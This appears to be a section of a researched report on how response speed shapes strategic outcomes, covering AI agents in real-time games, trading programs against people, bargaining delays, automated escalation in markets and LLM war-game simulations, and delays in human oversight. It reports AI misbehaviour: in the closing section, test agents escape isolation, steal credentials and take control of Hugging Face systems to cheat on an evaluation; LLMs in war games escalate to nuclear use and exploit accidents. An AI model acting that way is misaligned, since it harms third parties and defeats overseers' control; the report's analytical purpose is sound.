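### Combining a slow model with a fast one

An agent may be able to combine speed with reasoning by doing its slow thinking in parallel or in advance. Wen and colleagues tried the parallel approach on three games that advance at a fixed rate. Their reactive agent answers within each step of the game. Their planning agent thinks for as long as it needs, while the game continues with a default move. A third agent, AgileThinker, runs two models at once. One plans continuously, and the other reads the unfinished plan near the end of each step and picks a move.

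| Agent | Score as the games get harder | Score as time pressure rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Reactive** | From 0.89 to 0.15 | Steady |
| **Planning** | Not reported as an average | From 0.92 to 0.05 |
| **AgileThinker** | From 0.88 to 0.50 | From 0.90 to 0.58 |

A reasoning model that was cut off when its time ran out scored only 0.01, because it usually had not yet chosen a move. An ordinary model that gave short answers scored 0.39.

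Pan and colleagues found a similar reversal in October 2026, using newer models. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds to respond, and Jev, a model built to choose quickly among listed options, took half a second. When the games paused for each decision, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. But speed was far from enough to score well. Ten models answered in under a second, and their averages ranged from 1.7 to 16.6.

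Pan and colleagues then had GPT-6.1-sol coach Jev between games, which raised Jev's average to 24.2 without slowing its replies. The coaching worked only when GPT-6.1-sol could try out corrections in paused games and Jev could try the draft advice at full speed. When GPT-6.1-sol only read the records of Jev's failures and wrote advice, Jev's average was 13.1, slightly lower than with no coaching.

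A single model can also learn to limit how much it thinks. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to play Frogger and Snake while the games kept running. They showed it each new state of the game while it was still reasoning, and gradually sped the game up during training. A copy trained only on games that paused while it was thinking lost at least 97% of its score at the highest speed. On familiar Snake tasks at that speed, that copy scored 0.02, while the model trained on running games scored 0.85.

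Averaged over all speeds, the new model scored 33% higher on familiar tasks and 55% higher on new ones than the best method that did not involve training under a running clock. AgileThinker did poorly in these tests, averaging only 18% of the possible score on new tasks. The conditions were much harsher than Wen and colleagues', since the game moved on after every 50 to 400 tokens instead of every 4,000 to 32,000, and the model was far smaller. Running two models at once may therefore help only when the planner has time to produce something useful.

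In most of these games the agent plays against a clock, so the results show what it loses by being late but not how a rival would exploit the delay. They also suggest that the advantage of fast, shallow models over slow, careful ones may be temporary, because developers can train a careful model to answer sooner or use it to train a fast one.

### A game in which speed hardly mattered

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) measured speed in a game where agents could gain from coordinating. Four agents must each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth two points to an agent alone in the room, one point each to two agents that share it, and nothing to three or more. An agent that chooses the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. Only one agent knows which room is the death room. The agents talk for 35 seconds, then have another 35 seconds to vote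 for a room. Votes are final, and every agent sees them immediately.

Votes are binding, so an agent that votes early for a food room gives the others a reason to stay out. The game also runs in real time, so slower models get fewer turns. GPT-5.6 Terra was the fastest of the eight models tested, with a median turn of 2.4 seconds, and Grok 4.6 was the slowest, at 8.7 seconds. The models' median number of turns varied between 4 and 13.

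Yet the results were only weakly related to speed. When a model knew where the death room was, it got a food room to itself in 86% to 100% of games, with no pattern by speed. When it did not know, the fastest model ended up in the death room 33% of the time and the slowest 39%, but the second fastest did so only 25% of the time and one of the two slowest 34%. The fastest model did no better than chance, since each of the three uninformed agents has a one-in-three chance of landing in the death room if the agents spread out and the informed one avoids it.

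The rules probably explain much of this. An agent needs only one successful vote, and Casey and colleagues secretly accepted votes for 45 seconds after the deadline to avoid penalising slow models. Voting early also does little for an agent that does not know which rooms are safe. In the war game, however, each extra action could do damage, so a model that acted five times as often gained from nearly all of its extra moves.

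In a separate experiment with the same game, slowness may have hurt an honest agent. The informed agent was an open model running on the researchers' own server, and it replied more slowly than its three rivals. It usually kept its secret, and got a food room to itself in 80% of games. When Casey and colleagues modified it to be honest, it warned the others and got a room to itself in only 27% or 37% of games, depending on the method. They suggest that the faster agents may have acted on the warning before the slow one had secured a room. The rivals were also more willing to believe warnings than those in the main experiment, so speed may not be the whole explanation. A slow agent could protect itself by voting before it warned the others, provided they still had time to use the warning.

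Casey and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in their main comparison, which is that they compared different models without varying the speed of any one of them. A slow model may also reason better, and that could hide the disadvantage of being slow. Adding an artificial delay to half of one model's games would separate the effect of speed from that of reasoning ability.

### High-frequency negotiation

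*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomasev, Franklin et al., 2025) forecasts high-frequency negotiation, in which AI agents bargain with each other at machine speed, as a counterpart to high-frequency trading. Whether faster agents would get better terms depends largely on commitments and threats, but none of the experiments above tested those with one agent deliberately made faster than the other.

Coercive pricing would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give two copies of one model the pricing example from Brown and MacKay, let one copy respond instantly, and vary whether that copy could change its pricing rule during play. If the theory is right, both prices should roughly double when the rule is fixed and rise by only 5% to 14% when it can change. Using the same model on both sides would rule out a difference in intelligence as the explanation.

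The claim that a slow agent can gain by being unreachable also remains untested with language models. An experiment would need a slow agent that can make a final offer and then stop responding, and a fast agent that knows this. Liang and Xu's negotiations do not test the claim because they measured delay in rounds, and a round takes equally long for both sides. None of these studies has checked whether a fast agent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma defects more often when its partner is slow to retaliate.

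Language models might also depart from the theory because they can reply faster by reasoning less. A threat deters an agent only if the agent works out what will happen if it ignores the threat, and a model that skips its reasoning may not do this. Such a model would be hard to coerce, but it could also miss a warning that a slower model would have heeded. Experiments would therefore need to vary the amount of reasoning and the reply time separately, for instance by delaying a finished answer for a set time.

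## People dealing with faster machines

A fast trading program can give people better terms than a slow one does. *Speed traps* (Peng, Shachat and colleagues, 2023) reports this result from market experiments with 746 people, nearly all students at Wuhan University.

### Fast and slow programs in a double auction

The experiments used a double auction, the mechanism most stock exchanges use. Buyers post bids and sellers post asks whenever they like. When a bid meets an ask, one unit changes hands at whichever price was posted first. Each buyer privately knows what a unit is worth to them, and each seller privately knows what a unit costs them to supply. Each session had eight trading periods of two and a half minutes.

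There were always six buyers, and either one, two or six sellers. At a price of 260, supply equalled demand and the two sides would split the gains from trade almost equally. If the sellers could hold the price at 305, they would take 89% of the gains.

The programs were versions of Zero-Intelligence Plus, which Cliff and Bruten designed in 1997. A selling program sets its asking price at its cost plus a profit margin. It raises the margin when units trade for more than its asking price and lowers the margin when they trade for less. The fast version could post or change an order about once a second, and the slow version about once every five seconds. Only the fast version also adjusted its margin after orders that nobody accepted.

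In balanced markets, three people and three programs traded on each side. Fast programs took 30% of the total gains as buyers and 20% as sellers, while people took 25% and 24%, so each group ended up with about half. The fast buyers probably gained partly at the expense of the fast sellers, because programs traded with each other unusually often and the faster sellers tended to post the low early asks. Slow programs did slightly worse than people when buying and about equally well when selling.

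In unbalanced markets, programs filled one side and people the other. The table shows the share of the total gains that went to the traders in each role when they were people, slow programs or fast programs, with people always on the other side.

| Role | People | Slow programs | Fast programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six sellers** | 49% | 43% | 14% |
| **Two sellers** | 61% | 62% | 25% |
| **One seller** | 76% | 86% | 33% |
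| **Six buyers facing six sellers** | 50% | 53% | 17% |
| **Six buyers facing two sellers** | 37% | 41% | 5% |
| **Six buyers facing one seller** | 18% | 17% | 2% |

A single seller should be able to keep the price high, and the slow program did, averaging 306. The fast program averaged 242, lower than the price six competing sellers should reach. The gaps between fast programs and people are far too large to be due to chance, but those between slow programs and people could be, including the slow monopolist's apparent lead of ten percentage points.

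### Why the fast programs lost

These programs improved their own offers too quickly, whereas the shopping agents in the previous section lost out by accepting the first offer they received.

Suppose a selling program opens at 300 and cuts its price by 2 each time it can act without having made a sale. After 20 seconds, a program that acts every second has cut its price to 260, while one that acts every five seconds is still at 292. A buyer who waits those 20 seconds saves 40 in the first case and 8 in the second. The real programs used a more complicated rule, which also responded to other traders' prices. In a balanced market, these quick price cuts do less harm because fast buying programs raise their bids just as quickly.

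Peng and colleagues tested participants' reaction times before trading began, and people with faster reactions tended to earn more in the unbalanced markets. So the damage to fast programs seems to come from combining speed with a rule to concede whenever a second passes without a sale. The experiments cannot fully separate the effects of speed and the rule, since the slow programs both acted less often and ignored unfilled orders. Testing a fast program that ignored unfilled orders would show which difference mattered more.

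Holding out for a higher price can also reduce a seller's share of the gains. In simulations with programs in every role and a different pattern of costs and values, a slow monopolist sold at an average price of 345 and a fast one at 307. But the slow one sold fewer units and got 82% of the gains, compared with 85% for the fast one.

### What other experiments varied

The best-known earlier study, *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (2001), found that programs beat people. Das and his colleagues at IBM had the two trade in the same double auction for the first time. According to a review for the British government, Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, they ran six sessions with equal numbers of people and programs, and the programs earned about 41% more on average. The programs won all five sessions that used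 fast programs and the one that used slow programs. This suggests that speed is not the whole explanation, though a single slow session is thin evidence.

The IBM sessions gave traders all their orders at the start of each period. When the review team let orders arrive gradually, as they do on a real exchange, the programs no longer had a clear lead. In separate experiments, two members of that team, De Luca and Cliff, kept the double auction but changed the program's strategy. Their paper *Human-Agent Auction Interactions* reports that a design called Adaptive-Aggressive dominated. Peng and colleagues also cite a 2007 study by Gjerstad in which patient versions of a program did best and impatient ones did about as well as people.

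Whether people know that they are trading alongside programs can also matter. Foresight describes an experiment by Grossklags and Schmidt with 18 sessions, 12 of which included programs that looked for inconsistent prices. Markets with programs captured less of the possible gains than markets of people alone when the people did not know about the programs, and more when they did.

Speed is most clearly useful when a trader can take a mispriced offer. Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023) ran two linked markets in which programs profited from price differences between them. The faster programs were better at catching these differences, and the programs' profits reduced what people earned. This is close to latency arbitrage, where a trader only needs to arrive first and has no reason to improve its own offer.

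These programs all follow short formulas, but current language models can behave very differently. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, GPT-5.4 agents traded with each other in a double auction and had almost the opposite fault. They usually improved their offers by one cent at a time and waited for the gap between bids and asks to close. Rounds averaged 2.2 to 3.8 trades when there should have been six. A person who waited for such an agent to concede might get no deal. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini completed nearly all the trades, so people may need different tactics even for two models from the same company.

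When the other side made the first offer of the session, the same GPT-5.4 agents almost always opened at their own limit, which gave away their entire gain. A person might be able to exploit this weakness, and making the first offer might help them more than replying quickly. However, the experiment had no human traders, and it didn't test differences in speed because its agents took turns.

### How people interpret a pause

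In a negotiation, people also draw conclusions from how long the other side takes to respond. If a buyer accepts a price instantly, the seller may conclude that it was too low. In *Effect of Response Time on Perceptions of Bargaining Outcomes* (Srivastava and Oza, 2006), people were more satisfied with a deal when the other side accepted after a delay, which they took to mean that the other side had found the decision difficult. An AI agent that accepts immediately may therefore leave a person unhappy with a good price.

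A slow refusal also reveals something about how much a buyer values an item. In *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023), sellers made an offer and, if the buyer refused it, a second and final one. Buyers took longer to refuse good offers than bad ones. For example, a buyer who valued the item at 60 refused a price of 40 more slowly than one who valued it at 50. Sellers then made smaller price cuts for buyers who had hesitated. Buyers refused faster when they knew that sellers could see their timing, but their timing still revealed information about how much they valued the item.

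Sellers did not always use this information. Timing had little effect when it was visible from the start but nothing drew attention to it. Software can record every reply time, so a hesitant person may reveal more to an AI agent than to another person. The agent's own reply time need not reveal anything about its limit.

Outside the laboratory, the effects of delay are small. Fong and Waisman (2025), in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, studied millions of negotiations on eBay, where offers stay open for 48 hours and buyers take about six hours on average to make a counteroffer. When a buyer took twice as long to respond, the seller was 1.3 percentage points more likely to accept and 0.9 points more likely to refuse, and so less likely to keep haggling. The delay had no clear effect on the final price or on whether the item sold. When a seller took twice as long, the chance of a sale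 fell by 1.3 points, and the final price rose by only 74 cents relative to the buyer's first offer.

People may delay for reasons that also affect the bargain, such as having little interest in the item. Fong and Waisman therefore predicted each person's delay from how long the same person had taken in an earlier negotiation over something else. This method works only if whatever keeps a person away from eBay, such as a busy week, does not also change how they bargain. The results fit the idea that a slow bargainer seems less eager. Sellers may have lost sales because buyers could easily find another seller. Delay helped sellers more in the laboratory experiments in *Getting a Break in Bargaining*, where it made buyers willing to pay more, but only if they had not expected it.

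Recent experiments with AI assistants suggest that people read meaning into a machine's pauses too. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used an assistant based on GPT-4o that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer. They rated its thoughtfulness at 5.8 out of 7 with the shortest wait and 6.1 with either of the longer ones, although the same model wrote all the answers. Their trust in the answers did not clearly change. Of the people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

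But in open-ended conversation, slow replies can annoy people. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) asked 54 people to choose their favourite and least favourite virtual agents. Of these, 25 gave fast replies as the main reason for their favourite, and 22 blamed slow replies for their least favourite. Neither study involved bargaining. An AI agent that paused before accepting an offer might leave the other side happier, but people who know software can answer at once might see the pause as a trick.

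### What a slower person can do

A person facing a faster agent can delegate to their own agent, commit to a rule in advance, set a deadline, or convince the faster agent that they can't respond quickly.

Delegation has the most experimental evidence, but the results are mixed. The IBM programs earned far more than people did, but the fast buyers in Wuhan kept only 2% of the gains when they faced a single human seller, compared with 18% for human buyers. So before delegating, a person should find out how readily the agent improves its offers and whether it compares several of them, which matter more than its response time. The person also has to let the agent act without approving every move, or it will be about as slow as they are.

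A rule fixed in advance removes the need to react, as a maximum bid does on eBay. In a negotiation, a person could choose a limit beforehand and always wait the same time before replying, so that the other side learns nothing from hesitation. These experiments did not test that combination, but the double auctions suggest that holding firm works against a program that keeps improving its offers. Human monopolists who faced fast buying programs sold each unit for close to the most its buyer could pay, and took 97% of the gains. Against an agent that also holds firm, holding firm could easily end without a deal.

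People have less reason to rely on a deadline, because a faster agent can make the last offer before it, and can ignore it if the person would not walk away. Even a firm deadline may not hurry the agent. The GPT-5.4 traders knew that a round would end after a certain number of orders, but still passed up profitable trades. A rule that extends the talks after each new offer, like the one Amazon used in its auctions, protects a slow person better.

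Slowness can work as a commitment, and people may be able to convince others that they are slow more easily than software can. An agent that sends an offer at midnight can reasonably expect that its human counterpart will not see it before morning. But none of these experiments had a person make a final offer to a fast AI agent and then become unreachable. The eBay results, the closest field evidence, suggest that sellers who reply slowly lose sales. The loss could be larger with AI buyers, which can contact dozens of other sellers while they wait.

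## How fast automated replies can escalate a conflict

Between armed rivals, fast automated replies can prevent an attack or provoke one. A side that is certain of retaliation has little reason to attack. But if each side has to fire within minutes or lose its weapons, each has a reason to strike first in a crisis, and neither has much time to find out whether an alarm is false.

### The fear of being struck first

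In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a late reply fails to deter because the defector keeps profiting until it comes. A nuclear attack brings no such steady profit, so a submarine that can retaliate a week later should deter almost as well as a missile that can launch in minutes, as long as the attacker believes the submarine will survive. Speed matters most to a country whose weapons might not survive an attack.

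Suppose a country would lose 100 in a war that its rival starts and 60 in a war that it starts itself. If it waits, it loses 100 if the rival attacks and nothing otherwise, so striking first has the smaller expected loss whenever the country puts the chance of attack above 60%. If a first strike would destroy most of the rival's missiles, the country might lose only 10 by starting the war, and any chance of attack above 10% would be enough reason to strike. If most of the missiles would survive, it might lose 95 by starting the war, and it should wait unless it is more than 95% sure that an attack is coming.

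AI could make war more likely without controlling any weapon, for instance by persuading a government that a first strike would succeed. According to *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), which reports on a study by the research institute RAND, AI-controlled doomsday machines are unlikely, and the greater danger is that AI could encourage people to take apocalyptic risks themselves.

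The estimate $p$ also depends on how frightened the rival is. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational sides could drive each other towards war because each fears what the other fears. Suppose each side has a probability $h$ of attacking for reasons of its own. Otherwise it attacks out of fear, with a probability equal to a fraction $k$ of its estimate that the other will attack. The estimates settle at

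$$p = \frac{h}{1-(1-h)k}.$$

When $h$ is 10% and $k$ is 0.5, each side starts with an estimate of 10%, raises it to 14.5% after allowing for the other's fear, and ends at about 18%. If striking first matters more, so that $k$ is 0.9, the estimate rises from 10% to 53%.

Schelling (1960) argues in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that the best protection against accidental war is a force that can survive an attack. A meteor on a radar screen can start a war only if somebody decides to respond to it, and people who know that their weapons will survive can take time to check. Their rival knows this too, so it has less reason to fear a hasty attack and can also wait. By this reasoning, keeping some bombers in the air could make war less likely even if it caused more accidents. Disarmament could increase the risk of war if it left a country with too few weapons to be sure of retaliating.

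A country can instead rely on early warning and launch its missiles before the enemy's arrive. This may deter just as well, but whenever the alarm sounds, the country has to risk either starting a war by mistake or losing its means of retaliation.

### What a few more minutes are worth

Suppose a warning system produces 20 false alarms a year, and a real attack comes once a century on average. Suppose also that each five-minute check clears 90% of the remaining false alarms and never dismisses a real attack.

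| Time before a decision | Checks completed | Share of false alarms left | False alarms left per year | Chance that an open alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 minutes** | 0 | 100% | 20 | 0.05% |
| **5 minutes** | 1 | 10% | 2 | 0.5% |
| **10 minutes** | 2 | 1% | 0.2 | 5% |
| **15 minutes** | 3 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 33% |

Cutting the country's time from ten minutes to two means it has to decide how to respond to an uncleared false alarm 20 times a year instead of once in five years. Even an alarm that has passed two checks is about 95% likely to be false, so a country that launched its missiles in response would probably be starting a war.

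Real checks may do worse. If the second check relies on the same faulty sensor as the first and clears only half of the remaining false alarms, ten minutes of checking leaves 5% of the original number instead of 1%. Stricter checks can also miss an actual attack. Schelling points out that, for a given budget, a warning system that is less likely to mistake a seagull for an aircraft is generally more likely to do the reverse.

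### When small overreactions compound

Two automated systems can escalate without any false alarm if each replies slightly more strongly than the other. Suppose they take turns, with one reply every 2 seconds, and a person needs 10 minutes to arrive and intervene. By then the systems have made 300 replies. If each reply is 1% stronger than the action it answers, the last one is

$$1.01^{300} \approx 20$$

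times as strong as the action that started the exchange. At 2%, it is about 380 times as strong. If each reply is 1% weaker instead, the exchange dies down to about 5% of its original strength. So the overreaction causes the escalation, and speed determines how far it goes before anyone can intervene. Two governments that exchanged one reply a day would need 300 days to get as far.

In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon repeatedly raised their prices in response to each other. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that a colleague of Eisen's found two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook, listed for more than $1.7 million each. Eisen then watched the page and saw that once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at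 1.270589 times profnath's. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% a day. At that rate, a price of $135 takes just over seven weeks to reach $23.7 million.

Each seller's pricing rule made some sense on its own. Profnath's rule kept its price slightly below bordeebook's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook charged more because it did not own the book and needed enough margin to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered it. The price peaked on 18 April. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), profnath then noticed and cut its price to $106.23, after which bordeebook's price fell to $134.97.

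These programs made only one round of price changes a day. At one round every 2 seconds, the same climb would have taken less than two minutes. The loop lasted because neither program had an upper price limit and nobody was paying attention. It did little harm, since anyone who wanted the book could buy a used copy for about $35.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of the loss in the next fifteen minutes. No news explained the fall. Shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and then recovered.

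In the official account by two American regulators, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first, then started selling them, often to one another. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that this extra volume made the program sell faster. If 30,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program's target for the next minute would be 2,700. If fast traders then doubled the volume by passing contracts back and forth, the target would rise to 5,400, even though there were no new buyers.

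By 2:45 p.m., buyers were bidding for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. According to testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (2010), the price fell by 12.75 points in about half a second, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

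The causes are still disputed. The exchange contested the official account, according to Fortune (2016). In 2015 the American authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in 2020, but the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a different paper with the same short title, think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They found that orders far from the market price, like his, had almost no effect on later prices. Their data are consistent with the official account of the selling program.

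Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the five-second pause ended the crash. That afternoon, some reports of share trades were arriving late, and when the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label those trades as delayed. Prices started to recover just afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could again tell which prices were current, though Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary.

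The part that fast traders played is also easy to overstate. Kirilenko and colleagues compared their trading during the fall with the three previous days and found that it hardly changed. High-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts at once, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices fell further. Their usual trading gave the market little protection against someone else's large sale.

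Tomašev and colleagues, who forecast high-frequency negotiation, cite this research when they say trading algorithms triggered the crash, which they treat as a warning for markets made up of AI agents. The warning is fair, but in the official account the program that started the crash was not especially fast. It adjusted its selling to the previous minute's trading volume and ignored the price. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* quotes the regulators' conclusion that automated selling is especially risky when the program ignores price.

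If the trading pause did help, it shows that an automatic halt can work in a few seconds, long before a person could understand what is happening. But the exchange could stop every trader at once, and prices recovered the same afternoon. Two armed rivals have no third party that can stop them both, and neither can undo a strike.

### War games and simulated crises

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses a "flash war", in which automated weapons escalate too quickly for anyone to stop them. Unlike the bookseller loop and the flash crash, a flash war has not happened, so the evidence about it comes from games and simulations.

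In a war game that Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND ran for their 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, the speed of AI and autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also gave their systems more or less autonomy to show how determined they were. A threat is harder to withdraw once a machine controls it, and this kind of commitment wins a game of Chicken. A fast automated reply may therefore deter better because it is hard to withdraw, but this also makes mistakes harder to correct. The study was exploratory, and one game cannot show how often such escalation would happen.

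More recent simulations put language models in charge of countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five models went through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a conflict. All five escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, compared crises with and without deadlines. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, 12 of which had a deadline. On each turn, each side announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do, without seeing the other's choice. Payne scored the actions on a scale hidden from the models. Using tactical nuclear weapons scored at least 450, and all-out nuclear war scored 1,000.

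GPT-5.2's median peak rose from 175 in games without a deadline to 900 in games with one, and its record against other models went from no wins in four games to six in eight. Claude's median peak stayed at about 850, but its record fell from six wins in six games without a deadline to two in six with one. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on the last turn, against an opponent that expected more restraint.

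However, this is weak evidence about speed. The deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to think, and both sides always moved at the same time, so neither could reply sooner. GPT-5.2's behaviour resembles defection in a repeated game when the players know which round is last. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. Some involved fear of a first strike or a threat to the regime's survival, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario.

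In the games, after one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time, and no model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something. Credible threats did not reliably prevent escalation. Two copies of Claude, which mostly found each other credible, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, while two copies of GPT-5.2, which found each other equally credible, played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

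Payne's program also occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side responsible was told that this was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. The models sometimes treated an accident as an opportunity. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it unpredictable and that it could exploit this.

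Newer models have since replaced the three models, and results like these may depend on the set-up. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every game in English. It also cites an earlier comparison of models with national security experts, in which changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' answers. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that researchers need to calibrate both the AI players and the games before their findings can be more than anecdotal.

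In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves in several scenarios. He found that even models aware of the risk could get drawn into a spiral towards conflict, though he calls this evidence anecdotal. He imagines AI strategists trading dozens of moves a day while national leaders are afraid to take back control. At 48 moves a day, people would have half an hour for each one, so they could probably keep up, but they might not dare to pause while the other side's AI kept moving.

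### How automation could calm a crisis

Automation can also give people more time. In the false-alarm example, the number of checks matters more than the number of minutes. If software could complete each check in one minute with the same accuracy, two minutes would be enough to clear 99% of the false alarms. Faster checks help only if leaders don't shorten their own deadline in response.

Programmers can also limit how strongly a system replies, which helps even if only one side does it. Suppose one system still replies 1% more strongly each time, but the other never exceeds the action it is answering. After 300 replies, the exchange is about 4.4 times its initial strength, compared with 20 times if both systems escalate by 1%. If the restrained system replies 1% more weakly each time, the exchange stops growing.

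Experts reached a similar conclusion in a tabletop war game about encounters between uncrewed American and Chinese aircraft and ships. Two American research institutes, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, ran the game. According to Breaking Defense, the participants thought the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for their own craft even if China rejected the rules, or accepted and then broke them. The game did not measure how much the rules would reduce the risk.

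Restraint can also invite attack if a rival learns to rely on it. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was so predictably restrained that its opponents treated escalation as safe. A better rule might be to match a rival's actions up to a fixed limit and then stop, so that small attacks still get a reply but cannot set off an endless exchange.

Fast replies might help two rivals end an alert. Schelling worried that after a scare, both sides might stay ready to fire because whichever relaxed first would be exposed. He suggested working out a schedule in advance for standing down together. If each side can quickly see and match what the other does, they can stand down in small steps, since a side that cheats gains only a small advantage for a short time. Each side would need a reliable way to check that the other had stood down, and Schelling proposed keeping observers available whom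 either side could invite in to confirm it.

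## How the delay of human oversight changes the game

When an automated system goes wrong, it usually keeps doing harm until somebody stops it. *Oversight delay* is the time between the system's action and the moment a person can stop or reverse it.

The delay has four parts. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, understand the cause and decide what to do, and then the decision has to take effect. If the system does harm at a steady rate $h$, the harm before anyone intervenes is

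$$H = h\,(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{effect}}).$$

Suppose a shop's purchasing agent misreads a price list and wastes £50 a minute. The owner sees the alert after 20 minutes, takes 15 to find the cause and 5 to decide to suspend the agent, and then waits 10 for a technician to do it. By then the mistake has cost £2,500. A button that suspends the agent instantly would save £500, while an alert that the owner sees within a minute would save at least £950.

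If the agent worked ten times as fast, the same mistake would waste £500 a minute, and the owner would have to stop it in 5 minutes instead of 50 to keep the loss the same. The estimate is too low when harm compounds, as it did with the two booksellers' prices, and too high when the owner can undo some of the harm, such as by returning the goods.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost control of the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician had copied new code to seven of the program's eight servers and missed the eighth. Old code on that server no longer counted the shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders to the exchanges after the customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212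 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

That is about $10 million a minute, but only on average, because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight sold the shares.

Knight could have noticed the fault before it did any harm. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that named the error, but staff did not generally read such messages. Soon after trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up, but they had trouble understanding it because the account mixed trades from several sources and the monitoring software fell behind. Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians tried to repair it while it kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which set off the old code on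 those as well.

An automatic limit would not have had to wait for people to respond. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to the program that sent the orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. If those positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

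### The break-in at Hugging Face

In a July 2026 incident, the delay in human oversight was days rather than minutes. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software when agents it had meant to isolate got onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for information that would help them cheat on the test. This timeline, in UTC, combines a technical report by OpenAI with *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator.

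| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **27 June** | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual network activity during an earlier round of the tests. On-call staff advise that the tests need not stop. |
| **5 July** | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal server, and takes it offline. |
| **7 July** | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| **10 July, 09:40** | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. |
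| **11 July, 04:40** | An agent reads files on a Hugging Face server. |
| **11 July, 16:00** | An agent runs its own commands there, and others start to spread through the network. |
| **12 July, 01:30** | Many of the agents stop at the same time. |
| **13 July** | Hugging Face locks out the rest. |
| **19 July** | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate. |
| **20 July** | OpenAI connects its tests to the break-in and stops them. |

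Hugging Face therefore took about two days to shut the agents out, and OpenAI stopped its tests a week later. The agents that stopped on 12 July included the main coordinators of the attack, and METR does not know why they stopped. The break-in might have gone much further if those agents had kept running until Hugging Face acted.

The harm came in steps. More than 11 hours passed between the first stolen file and the first command. Less than 13 hours after that, the agents had administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's systems. A person who stepped in by lunchtime on Saturday 11 July would probably have prevented most of the damage, while one who stepped in on Sunday afternoon would have prevented little of it.

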